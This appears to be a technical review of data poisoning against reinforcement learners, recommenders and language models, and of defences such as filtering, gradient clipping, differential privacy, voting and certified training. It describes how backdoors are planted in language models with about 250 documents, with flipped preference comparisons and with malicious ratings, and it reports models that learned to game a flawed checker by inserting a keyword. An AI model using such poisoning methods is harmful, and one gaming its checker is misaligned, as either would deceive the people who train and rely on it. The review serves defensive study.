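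Zhang and colleagues instead studied how large each change must be to poison Q-learning. In the two-state task from the last section, staying is worth 10, moving is worth 9 and the discount factor is 0.9. Their formulas show that an attacker who wants the learner always to move will fail if each change must be smaller than 0.05, and can succeed if changes may exceed 0.95. The formulas don't settle what happens between those limits, but in this task it would be enough to subtract just over 0.5 from every reward for staying and add the same amount to every reward for moving.

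Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present the upper threshold as a special case of their theorem, but the two results allow different attacks, so a learner can be safe from cheap attacks and still be open to small changes in every episode. In the earlier example of a single choice between 0.4 and 0.8, with separate parameters, suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most 0.3. By the threshold of Zhang and colleagues, the attack succeeds, for instance by raising the target's reward to 0.7 and lowering the other action's to 0.5, but the attacker then has to change rewards in every episode. No cheap attack exists, because the program requires the target's reward to stay at 0.4 and the other action's reward can't fall below 0.5.

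### Tests on learned features

Few realistic tasks are linear in features known in advance. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which a task is approximately linear. CTRL involves randomness, so repeated runs on the same task gave different features. The program predicted that some of these versions were vulnerable and others robust. For each of four tasks, they collected 100 versions predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

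| Task | What counted as success for the attacker | Attack succeeded, predicted vulnerable | Attack failed, predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Learner does not reach its goal | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | Robot runs backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Car stays mostly on the wrong side | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Pole stays near 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The team also fitted a straight line to the early growth of the attack cost. Later costs fell below this line in every version predicted to be vulnerable, but not in 92% to 100% of the others. Both measures suggest that the program's predictions are at least partly right, though 20,000 episodes can't prove how a cost grows in the long run. The success criterion for FrozenLake is also generous, since it would count an attack as successful even if the learner had just learned badly.

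The results are weaker evidence about the original tasks. The same task produced both vulnerable and robust versions, so the prediction depends on the learned features. The team obtained these versions partly by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand, and the features became more alike as CTRL converged. Some of the robust versions may therefore be poor descriptions of the task. The paper acknowledges that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, but its conclusion that intrinsic robustness "remains a strong safeguard" in applied systems goes beyond what these tests show.

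Errors in the features are a particular concern because a developer would have to learn the features from data, and in artificial linear tasks even small amounts of noise in them often reversed the prediction. Moderate noise in the reward parameters rarely changed the prediction unless the gap was within 0.1 of zero. At the highest noise level, predictions for those borderline tasks were right only 60% of the time.

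### Learners that train by gradient steps

The theorem covers no-regret learners, but many learners that train by gradient steps aren't guaranteed to be no-regret. Some Q-learners, for example, keep choosing at random in 10% of episodes however long they train. With two actions, such a learner takes the one the attacker doesn't want in about 5% of episodes. An attacker who lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0 each time changes rewards by an average of about 0.04 per episode, indefinitely. This attack isn't cheap by the definition, although the changes total only about 400 over 10,000 episodes.

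The reason shared parameters protect a learner does apply to gradient steps. In the one-parameter example, suppose an attacker has pushed θ down to −0.2, so that the learner prefers the target action. If the loss is half the squared error, a true reward of 0.4 for that action gives the gradient (0.5θ − 0.4) · 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, nine such episodes make θ positive again, and the learner returns to the other action. The attacker therefore has to keep pushing, and the total poisoning required grows in proportion to T. With separate parameters, training on the target action never corrects the estimate for the other action, so a single large push lasts until the learner tries the other action again.

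As with the parameters that a supervised poisoner can't reach, this protection comes from how data and parameters are connected, and an attacker can't remove it by knowing more. But the calculation assumes fixed features, and a deep network changes its features as it trains. False rewards could train it to represent two actions more separately, which would weaken the protection. In the tests, the amount of poisoning needed followed a similar pattern against a learner built on CTRL, which learns features with a neural network. That learner also adds a bonus for uncertain actions, which standard PPO doesn't, so the tests don't show how well the program would predict attacks on PPO.

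## What happens in language models, which learn from text and from preferences?

Language models go through two kinds of training, and poisoning works differently in each. In pre-training, which is supervised learning, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Most developers then fine-tune it on example answers, using the same loss. In preference training, which follows, developers either fit a reward model to human comparisons and run reinforcement learning on its scores, as with InstructGPT, or fit the language model itself to the comparisons directly.

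The pieces of text, or tokens, are words or parts of words. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient with respect to one token's score is

(the token's probability) − (1 if it came next, otherwise 0)

This is the error p − y from logistic regression, with thousands of classes instead of two. It never exceeds 1 in size, which limits how hard any document, however strange, can push each score. But anyone who writes a document controls both the inputs and the labels, because every word serves as the label for the words before it.

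### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest test of pre-training poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

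Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would produce normal text until the trigger appeared, and gibberish after it. To detect this, the team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher for less predictable text. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was noticeably degraded.

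With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show that with 250 documents the backdoor appeared about halfway through training in the larger models, but only in the last quarter in the smallest one, where it was also weakest.

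The team put the poison straight into the datasets, so no filter could remove it. They pre-trained no models above 13 billion parameters, and planted only simple behaviours during pre-training. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic fine-tuning and preference training. As a rough substitute, they took models that switched from English to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 examples almost eliminated the attack in a smaller open model, Pythia-6.9B.

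### A share or a fixed number?

Twenty times more clean text didn't dilute the backdoor the way extra honest labels diluted the planted −9 in the earlier one-parameter example. This may seem odd, because under the cancellation condition the share of poisoned data matters.

The likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger. Suppose the one-parameter model gets a second parameter, φ, so that it predicts θ for ordinary inputs and θ + φ for inputs with the trigger. The clean labels hold θ at 1, and the attacker wants a prediction of −9 after the trigger, so φ has to go from 0 to −10. Clean examples produce no gradient for φ. If each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap, 100 of them close 63% of it and 250 close 92%, however many clean examples come in between. Obscure films are easy to move in a recommender for much the same reason, since few honest ratings hold them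 in place.

In a real network, the behaviour after the trigger shares parameters with everything else, so clean training weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B with poisoned text, then continued with clean text, and the backdoor slowly faded. During the poisoning, they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. The team suspects that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of separate training steps.

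Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages more than 80% of the time from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted the success rate with the formula

success = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The team warns that many other formulas would fit equally well.

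The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only for a given training procedure. Other training settings affected it more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned, the effect of poisoned examples seen at the start mostly wore off, and those seen at the end had little effect if the learning rate had by then fallen close to zero.

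A fixed amount of poison may also not be enough if ordinary text covers the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They set the poisoned share at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. The models came to favour the attacker's company, and for a given share the effect was roughly the same at every size, especially at the higher shares. But the largest model was trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, so it should have shifted more if only the number mattered. This is only weak evidence that the share matters instead, since the effect may have reached a ceiling. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and a model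 with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely a comment on a web page is to end up in a training set. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, text extraction preserved 72% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of them without a comment section, to get 250 comments into the training set.

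That calculation combines two different kinds of poison. The inserted comments were readable questions and answers averaging 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that using a model to rewrite web text before training removes the gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of false claims. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data included, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

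### When poison damages the whole model

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the clean data everywhere. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how fast this damage grows with the poisoned share, ε. They pre-trained pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

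This was surprising because a smooth loss should give an exponent of 2. Near the clean optimum, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, where g is the difference between the average poisoned and clean gradients. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement. In the example with honest labels of 1, if a share ε of the labels is −9, training ends at θ = 1 − 10ε and the clean loss is 50ε², so doubling ε quadruples the loss. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds in general for smooth losses with a well-defined minimum, so a fractional exponent must come from something else.

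The solvable model is a regression that caps the size of rare, very large examples. It has P parameters and D examples, and each example carries information about only one parameter. The size of a clean example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q makes very large examples more common. The learner trims every example to a cap τ. A low cap discards information from the large clean examples, while a high cap lets the attacker shift the poisoned labels further, because the shift is proportional to τ. The theory assumes that τ is set to minimise the total damage.

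If P and D grow together, each parameter gets only a few examples. Most parameters get no poison, but one that does has too little clean data to outweigh it, so its error is of order τ. For constants K and C, the total damage is

Kτ^(−q) + Cετ²

The best cap grows as ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

If there is far more data than there are parameters, every parameter gets many clean examples and many poisoned ones. The poison shifts each parameter by an amount proportional to ετ, and the damage is proportional to

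(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)²

where A and B are constants. The best cap now grows as ε^(−1/q), which makes the damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The table shows what these exponents mean for q = 2.

| Setting | Exponent | Exponent for q = 2 | Fall in damage if the poisoned share falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | 2 | 2 | 10,000-fold |
| Far more examples than parameters | 2 − 2/q | 1 | 100-fold |
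| Few examples per parameter | q/(q + 2) | 0.5 | 10-fold |

Simulations of the regression matched both fractional exponents. The connection to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time acts like a cap, because the model hasn't yet learned the directions in which its loss curves only slightly. This requires a particular distribution of curvatures, and they give numerical evidence for it from a model with 168 million parameters.

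The theory doesn't explain the 250-document result. It predicts perplexity on clean text without a trigger, and its formulas imply that a fixed number of poisoned examples does less damage as the dataset grows. The case with few examples per parameter resembles a backdoor, because one poisoned example can dominate a parameter that has little clean data. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is an extreme version of this. But the theory averages the damage over all parameters, while a backdoor test measures only the model's behavior after the trigger.

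### What one flipped comparison does

The standard model of human comparisons, called Bradley-Terry, gives each answer a reward R, and the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

p = e^R(a) / (e^R(a) + e^R(b))

If the person chose a, the loss is −log p. Suppose the reward is linear, so that R(a) = θ·ψ(a), where ψ(a) is a list of the answer's features. Let d = ψ(a) − ψ(b). The gradient is then −(1 − p)d. If an attacker flips the recorded choice, the gradient becomes pd, a change of d. Flipping a label in logistic regression also changes the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current θ.

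When the reward model is 90% sure that people prefer answer a, each honest comparison pushes it toward a with a strength of 0.1 and each flipped one pushes it away with a strength of 0.9, so nine honest comparisons balance one flipped one. If many people compare the same two answers and all prefer a, but an attacker flips a tenth of the records, training settles at 90%. The attacker would have to flip more than half of the records to reverse the preference.

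Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces R(a) with β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to answer a, and β is a constant. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that when the policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's score is linear in its features, a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of βd or −βd. The attacker must then choose flips whose shifts add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target parameters. This is the cancellation condition again, but the attacker can only use comparisons already in the dataset.

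The theorem also gives a minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 20, that is 100 flips. Since the loss is a sum over comparisons, doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of attackers who add new comparisons, which found that the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In these cases the poisoned share of the data matters, because honest comparisons directly oppose the attacker.

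Even with enough flips, an attack may be impossible if the available shifts point in the wrong directions. Finding out whether any combination of flips works is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues designed two approximate methods. On a public dataset of human preferences, their greedy method performed much better when the shifts were less alike. For neural networks, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters, so an attacker can't add up fixed shifts.

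### Choosing which comparisons to flip

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested attacks on reward models for simulated control tasks, recommendation and text. The attacker could flip a limited number of preference comparisons to promote or demote chosen outcomes. One type of attack followed the gradient and rounded the result, as attacks on recommenders do. The other ranked the comparisons by how closely they resembled the target outcome and flipped the closest ones.

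In the most extreme case, safety training for the language model LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the comparisons gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100%. In many other tests, the attacker needed to flip 1% to 10%, and results varied widely between tasks. The simple ranking often worked as well as the gradient method and sometimes much better.

The linear case suggests why ranking works so well. A flip moves θ by an extra −ηd, so it changes the target's reward by −ηd·ψ(target). This product tends to be large when one of the two compared options resembles the target and the other doesn't. The attacker can find such comparisons without calculating how a flip would affect the whole training run.

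The damage from flipping preference comparisons depends on which ones are flipped as well as how many. *SAFER* (2025) reports tests in which flipping up to 5% of comparisons at random barely changed a reward model. Flipping the same number, selected using internal features related to safety, badly damaged the model's safety judgements but left its judgement of ordinary chat intact.

### Poison at two stages

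A poisoned reward model still has to influence the chatbot. The usual reinforcement learning step maximises

average reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

The distance term discourages the chatbot from changing too much. Unlike in DPO, the chatbot now learns from answers that it wrote itself.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied how poison in fine-tuning interacts with poison in the preference comparisons, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught refusals gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% after fine-tuning. Clean preference training with either DPO or reinforcement learning then reduced the success rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested the final model would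 have thought the backdoor was gone.

The backdoor was only dormant. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons brought the attack's success rate close to 100% on the smallest model, while an attacker who poisoned only comparisons needed to poison 2% of them. With reinforcement learning, poisoning either 5% of the comparisons or the fine-tuning data alone had little effect, but doing both reactivated the backdoor.

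The difference probably comes from exploration. A false reward can only reinforce answers that the chatbot writes, so a chatbot that always refuses never receives it. The fine-tuning poison makes harmful answers likely enough for the false reward to reinforce them. DPO doesn't need the fine-tuning poison because its dataset already contains both answers.

### Users who rate answers

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. A malicious user can choose the question and the rating but can't write the chatbot's answer. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who gets around this by asking the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the answer when it is the false one. The randomness matters because the user can't upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and upvoting one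 that it always gives produces almost no gradient.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, using KTO, a method that learns from ratings of individual responses instead of comparisons between responses. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5% before the training. This rose to 65% if the user had also included the question in the prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

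The number of malicious ratings again mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones gave the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% for the untouched model. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback, which is about other things, pushes it nearly at right angles to that direction. This is the same explanation as for the trigger that never appears in clean text.

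The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, it went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. When 5,000 of 10,000 were malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of freely written solutions with only 200 malicious ratings. The team suspects that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it something new. They describe the results with DPO as comparable, but the reported rates are far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. The experiments didn't simulate any filtering of the ratings before training, which a chatbot company might do.

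### Rewards from a checker

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judgement with a program that checks the model's answer against a key or runs tests on its code. This leaves no preferences to poison, but the questions, the key and the tests can all be wrong.

A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward, which acts as a baseline. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share m of correct ones, at random. The average reward is then f for an incorrect answer and 1 − m for a correct one, and the difference between them is

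J = 1 − f − m

With f and m both at 0.2, J is 0.6, so the learning signal is 60% of its normal strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that such errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. If J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. The paper's programming experiments reproduce this change at J = 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to rescale the rewards so that the average gradient is correct again, but this requires knowing the error rates.

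Experiments partly support this tolerance of random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. But another model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most common mistake. Replacing 30% did little harm in most settings, and some models tolerated 70% on some subjects, while others got worse at 50%.

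*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes part of this evidence, arguing that some of the labels an earlier study treated as wrong were correct. This objection matters for determining how accurate an answer key must be, but an attacker has no reason to make errors at random.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another model served as the checker and tended to accept certain opening phrases, 94% of the answers became just "Thought Process:". These flaws were either researchers' tests or accidents, but an attacker who could plant one would only have to do it once. The model would then learn to exploit it without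 further intervention, whereas the attackers in the earlier theory had to keep changing rewards as the learner acted.

Attackers can also poison training without touching the checker. When several machines train together, they may share their written answers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes attacks in which one participant poisons the others through the text of its answers alone. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset.

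## Which defences carry over from one kind of learner to another?

How well a defence carries over depends mostly on whether it acts on the data before training, on the gradients during training, or on the finished models by having several of them vote. Bad pictures, bad accounts and bad game records look nothing like each other, so each needs its own filter, whereas limiting gradients works on any learner trained with them. Most proofs that a defence works assume the dataset exists before training starts, so they don't cover a reinforcement learner that is still gathering data.

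### Cleaning the data

Many filters compare the training data with a set of examples that someone has checked and found clean. These sets take a lot of work to build, often with 100 to 10,000 examples, and they must contain no poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a test in which one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector do worse than a random baseline.

Their own method, SAGE, needs only 22 checked pictures from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a separate set of pictures turns each picture into a list of features, so that similar pictures get similar lists. SAGE then estimates the probability that picture i is poisoned as

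ĝᵢ = Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ e^(τ·sim(i, j))

The sums run over the checked pictures, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, and sim is the cosine between two feature lists. The scale τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. If τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.6 to each of two clean ones, the estimate is 0.91. SAGE removes every picture with an estimate of at least 0.5.

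In tests of three targeted attacks, each with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned pictures on average for each attack. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials before cleaning, depending on how much the attacker could alter each picture, and in at most 5% afterwards. SAGE removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed pictures were clean. A filter called EPIC, which needs no checked examples, matched the 5% success rate in one setting but removed 40% of the training set. SAGE did less well against backdoors, cutting the success rate of one from 91% to 13% but leaving another at 46%.

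The method assumes that the defender has already caught two poisoned examples and that the rest resemble them. The formula isn't specific to images, so a developer could apply it to user accounts or game records, given features that make the poisoned ones look alike. Han and colleagues tested it only on images.

A recommender's operator can examine whole accounts, for instance by checking how far each account's ratings are from the items' averages. An attacker can plan for such checks, as Li and colleagues did by keeping the mean and spread of their fake ratings close to what is usual for each film.

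If fake accounts get through, the other ratings may offer little protection. In the Yelp experiment, the fake accounts would have outnumbered an average target's honest raters. Suppose 20 honest users give a restaurant 3 stars and 58 fake ones give it 5. The average is 4.5 and the median is 5, so switching to the median, a more robust statistic, increases the error. A backdoor in a language model poses the same problem when every document that contains the trigger is poisoned. Defences that rely on the majority fail wherever the attacker supplies most of the relevant data, even if the attacker's share of the whole dataset is tiny.

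### Limiting each gradient

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size. In the earlier example with nine labels of 1 and a planted −9, the planted label held θ at 0. If the program clips every gradient to the range −1 to 1, the planted example has a gradient of size 1, and the other nine balance it at θ = 8/9, or about 0.89. A planted label of −9,000 would give the same result.

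Clipping carries over well. If the ten labels are rewards in state B, one of them false, a Q-learner's estimate for B settles at 0.89 instead of 1. A state A that leads to B then gets a bootstrapped target of 0.80 instead of 0.90, so limiting the error in B also limits the error that spreads to A. The cost is that clipping treats honest surprises in the same way. A reinforcement learner that wins a rare and large reward may produce a large gradient for a good reason, and clipping makes it slower to learn from the win. Robust aggregation has a similar difficulty, because records from a rarely visited state can produce gradients unlike all the others. (Multi-Krum also lets through poison that stays close to the honest average, as an earlier section described.)

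Adding random noise to clipped gradients gives a guarantee called differential privacy. Its inventors wanted to stop a published model from revealing any one person's data. A randomised training procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr(training on the first gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(training on the second gives a model in S) + δ

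where ε and δ are small. A procedure that hardly depends on any one record also hardly depends on a poisoned one. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, changing r records multiplies ε by r, so the protection weakens steadily as the attacker's budget grows.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a certificate for learners that train on fixed records. The guarantee extends to anything one calculates from the model, including the reward its policy earns. If the clean policy's expected return is J, returns lie between 0 and b, and ε and δ cover all the records the attacker may change, a policy trained on poisoned data earns at least

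e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, that is half of J. The noise can cover single steps or whole recorded games. Covering whole games is safer if the attacker was present during data collection, because one false observation can alter everything that follows in the game.

On the Atari game Freeway, Liu and colleagues certified that the expected score would fall by less than half even if an attacker poisoned 7.17% of the recorded games. On Breakout the figure was 2.05%. They also certified a simulated running robot with continuous actions. The certificates hold with a stated probability because the team had to estimate the expected score from 500 games played by 50 separately trained policies.

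The noise used to obtain a certificate lowers performance even when nobody attacks. One Q-learner's average score on Freeway fell from 20.1 without noise to between 16.0 and 16.9 with it. On Breakout, a second algorithm's score fell from 389 to 103 at the highest noise level.

### Voting among several models

A developer can also split the data into many parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models by vote. One poisoned example then affects only one model. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning. A fixed formula assigns each recorded game to one of 50 parts using only that game's contents, so adding a game can't change where the others are assigned. An ordinary algorithm trains a policy on each part, and in every state the combined policy takes the action with the most votes.

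If the attacker adds or removes K games, at most K of the 50 policies change. Each changed policy can move one vote from the winning action to the runner-up, so the winning action is safe if it leads by more than 2K votes. Suppose 32 policies vote to brake and 18 to drive on. The lead is 14, so adding or removing up to six games cannot change the decision. Replacing a game counts as two changes, because the old game and the new one may belong to different parts.

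The argument doesn't depend on gradients, bootstrapping or the training algorithm, so it carries over to any learner that has a fixed dataset and chooses among separate options. Wu and colleagues also added up votes over the last few states, assuming that a good action in one moment is usually good in the next. This strengthened the certificates on Freeway, where the assumption holds, but often weakened them on Breakout.

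The table compares the two methods when both protect the same Q-learning algorithm, at the noise level where their scores are closest. The last column shows how many games, on average, can be changed without altering a given decision.

| Game | Method | Average score without an attack | Changed games tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
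| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |

Differential privacy does much better than COPA on Freeway and slightly better on Breakout. Liu and colleagues report a far larger gap for total reward on Freeway, where COPA tolerates poisoning of 0.008% of games and their own method tolerates 7.17%. These percentages are hard to compare because they probably come from datasets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 games, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of a game. The methods also certify different things. COPA bounds the reward from one starting point by searching every sequence of actions that poisoning could cause. The number of sequences grows so fast that the search covers only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600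 in Breakout. The search also requires a game without randomness.

Voting could protect a recommender in the same way if each account were assigned to only one part, though each model would then be trained on very few ratings of obscure items. For a large language model, training 50 copies from scratch would cost a great deal, even with a fiftieth of the text for each. The certificate would also be weak, because 250 poisoned documents can reach all 50 parts. The actual protection might be better than the certificate guarantees. If each model needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, as in the experiments in the last section, an attacker would need roughly 6,500 to control 26 of the 50 models, a majority.

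Randomised smoothing uses a similar vote without splitting the data. In the version for false labels, the developer randomly flips some of the labels, trains a model, and repeats this many times with new flips. Suppose each of two possible labels flips with a probability of 0.3. If an attacker changes one label, the probability of any given set of noisy labels changes by a factor of at most 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. When 99% of the models agree on an answer, the other answer starts at 1%, and four changed labels can raise it to at most 30%. Five could raise it to 69%, a majority, so the certificate covers only up to four changed labels. The argument is the same as for differential privacy, but with noise added to the labels instead of the gradients. Sosnin and colleagues note that the smoothing method they used for comparison covers only linear models and flipped labels.

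### Every model that the poison could produce

The voting and noise defences both change how the developer trains the model. Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, can often certify an ordinary training run without changing it, provided that the data order, starting parameters and settings stay fixed.

Let T(D) be the set of datasets that the attacker can turn the clean dataset D into. The method computes a region Θ that contains the trained parameters for every dataset in T(D). For any measure of damage A,

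largest A over the datasets in T(D) ≤ largest A over the parameters in Θ

Checking every possible dataset is infeasible, but researchers already knew from work on altered inputs how to approach checking a region of parameters. If every model in Θ labels a picture correctly, no permitted poisoning can make the trained model mislabel it. A failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, because Θ may contain parameters that no dataset produces.

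The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. At every training step, the program

1. calculates the range of outputs the network could give for each example, given the current limits on the parameters;
2. works backwards through the network to get a range for each example's gradient;
3. combines these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for up to n changed examples;
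4. updates the limits, subtracting the largest possible gradient from the lower limit and the smallest possible gradient from the upper one.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the gradient θ − y, where y is the label. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and ten labels of 1, and the attacker may move one label by up to 1 in either direction. The average label then lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At θ = 0 the average gradient is between −1.1 and −0.9, so after one step the exact limits on θ are 0.09 and 0.11.

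In the second step, θ itself is uncertain. The average gradient could be as low as 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01 or as high as 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79. The new limits are

0.09 − 0.1 · (−0.79) = 0.169 and 0.11 − 0.1 · (−1.01) = 0.211

The true range is narrower. Two steps with an average label of m give θ = 0.19m, which lies between 0.171 and 0.209. The interval method loses precision because its lower limit combines a starting value of 0.09 with a gradient that could only occur at 0.11.

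The excess grows with every step. In this example, the true range is 0.18 wide after 20 steps and never exceeds 0.2. The interval is 1.15 wide after 20 steps and about 23 wide after 50, which is too wide to give a useful guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data.

With many parameters, the bound has two more sources of slack. The program bounds each parameter as if the attacker had changed whichever n examples would move that parameter the most, although a real attacker must choose one set of n examples for all of them. It also allows n changes in every batch. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single gradient could be infinitely large, so the program has to clip every entry of every gradient to between −κ and κ. The n planted examples then contribute at most nκ in either direction, but the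 certificate covers only a training run that uses the same clipping.

A second version avoids most of the slack by tracking how the quantities depend on one another. It uses one yes-or-no variable per training example for whether the attacker changed it, and others for whether each neuron is active. The training steps become equations that link these variables, and a mixed-integer solver searches for the smallest and largest final value of each parameter. In the example, the changed label must be the same in both steps, so the solver would return [0.171, 0.209].

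Sosnin and colleagues compared the versions on a classifier with 10 parameters, trained on 128 points in 14 batches, when an attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the limits on all the parameters.

| Method | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 |
| Mixed-integer, one batch at a time | 198.5 | 290 |
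| Mixed-integer, whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The team also trained the classifier with every possible single flip. For each parameter, some flip reached the limit that the whole-run version had computed, so those limits could not be tighter. Solving one batch at a time lost most of the advantage, which suggests that the links between steps matter more than precision within each step.

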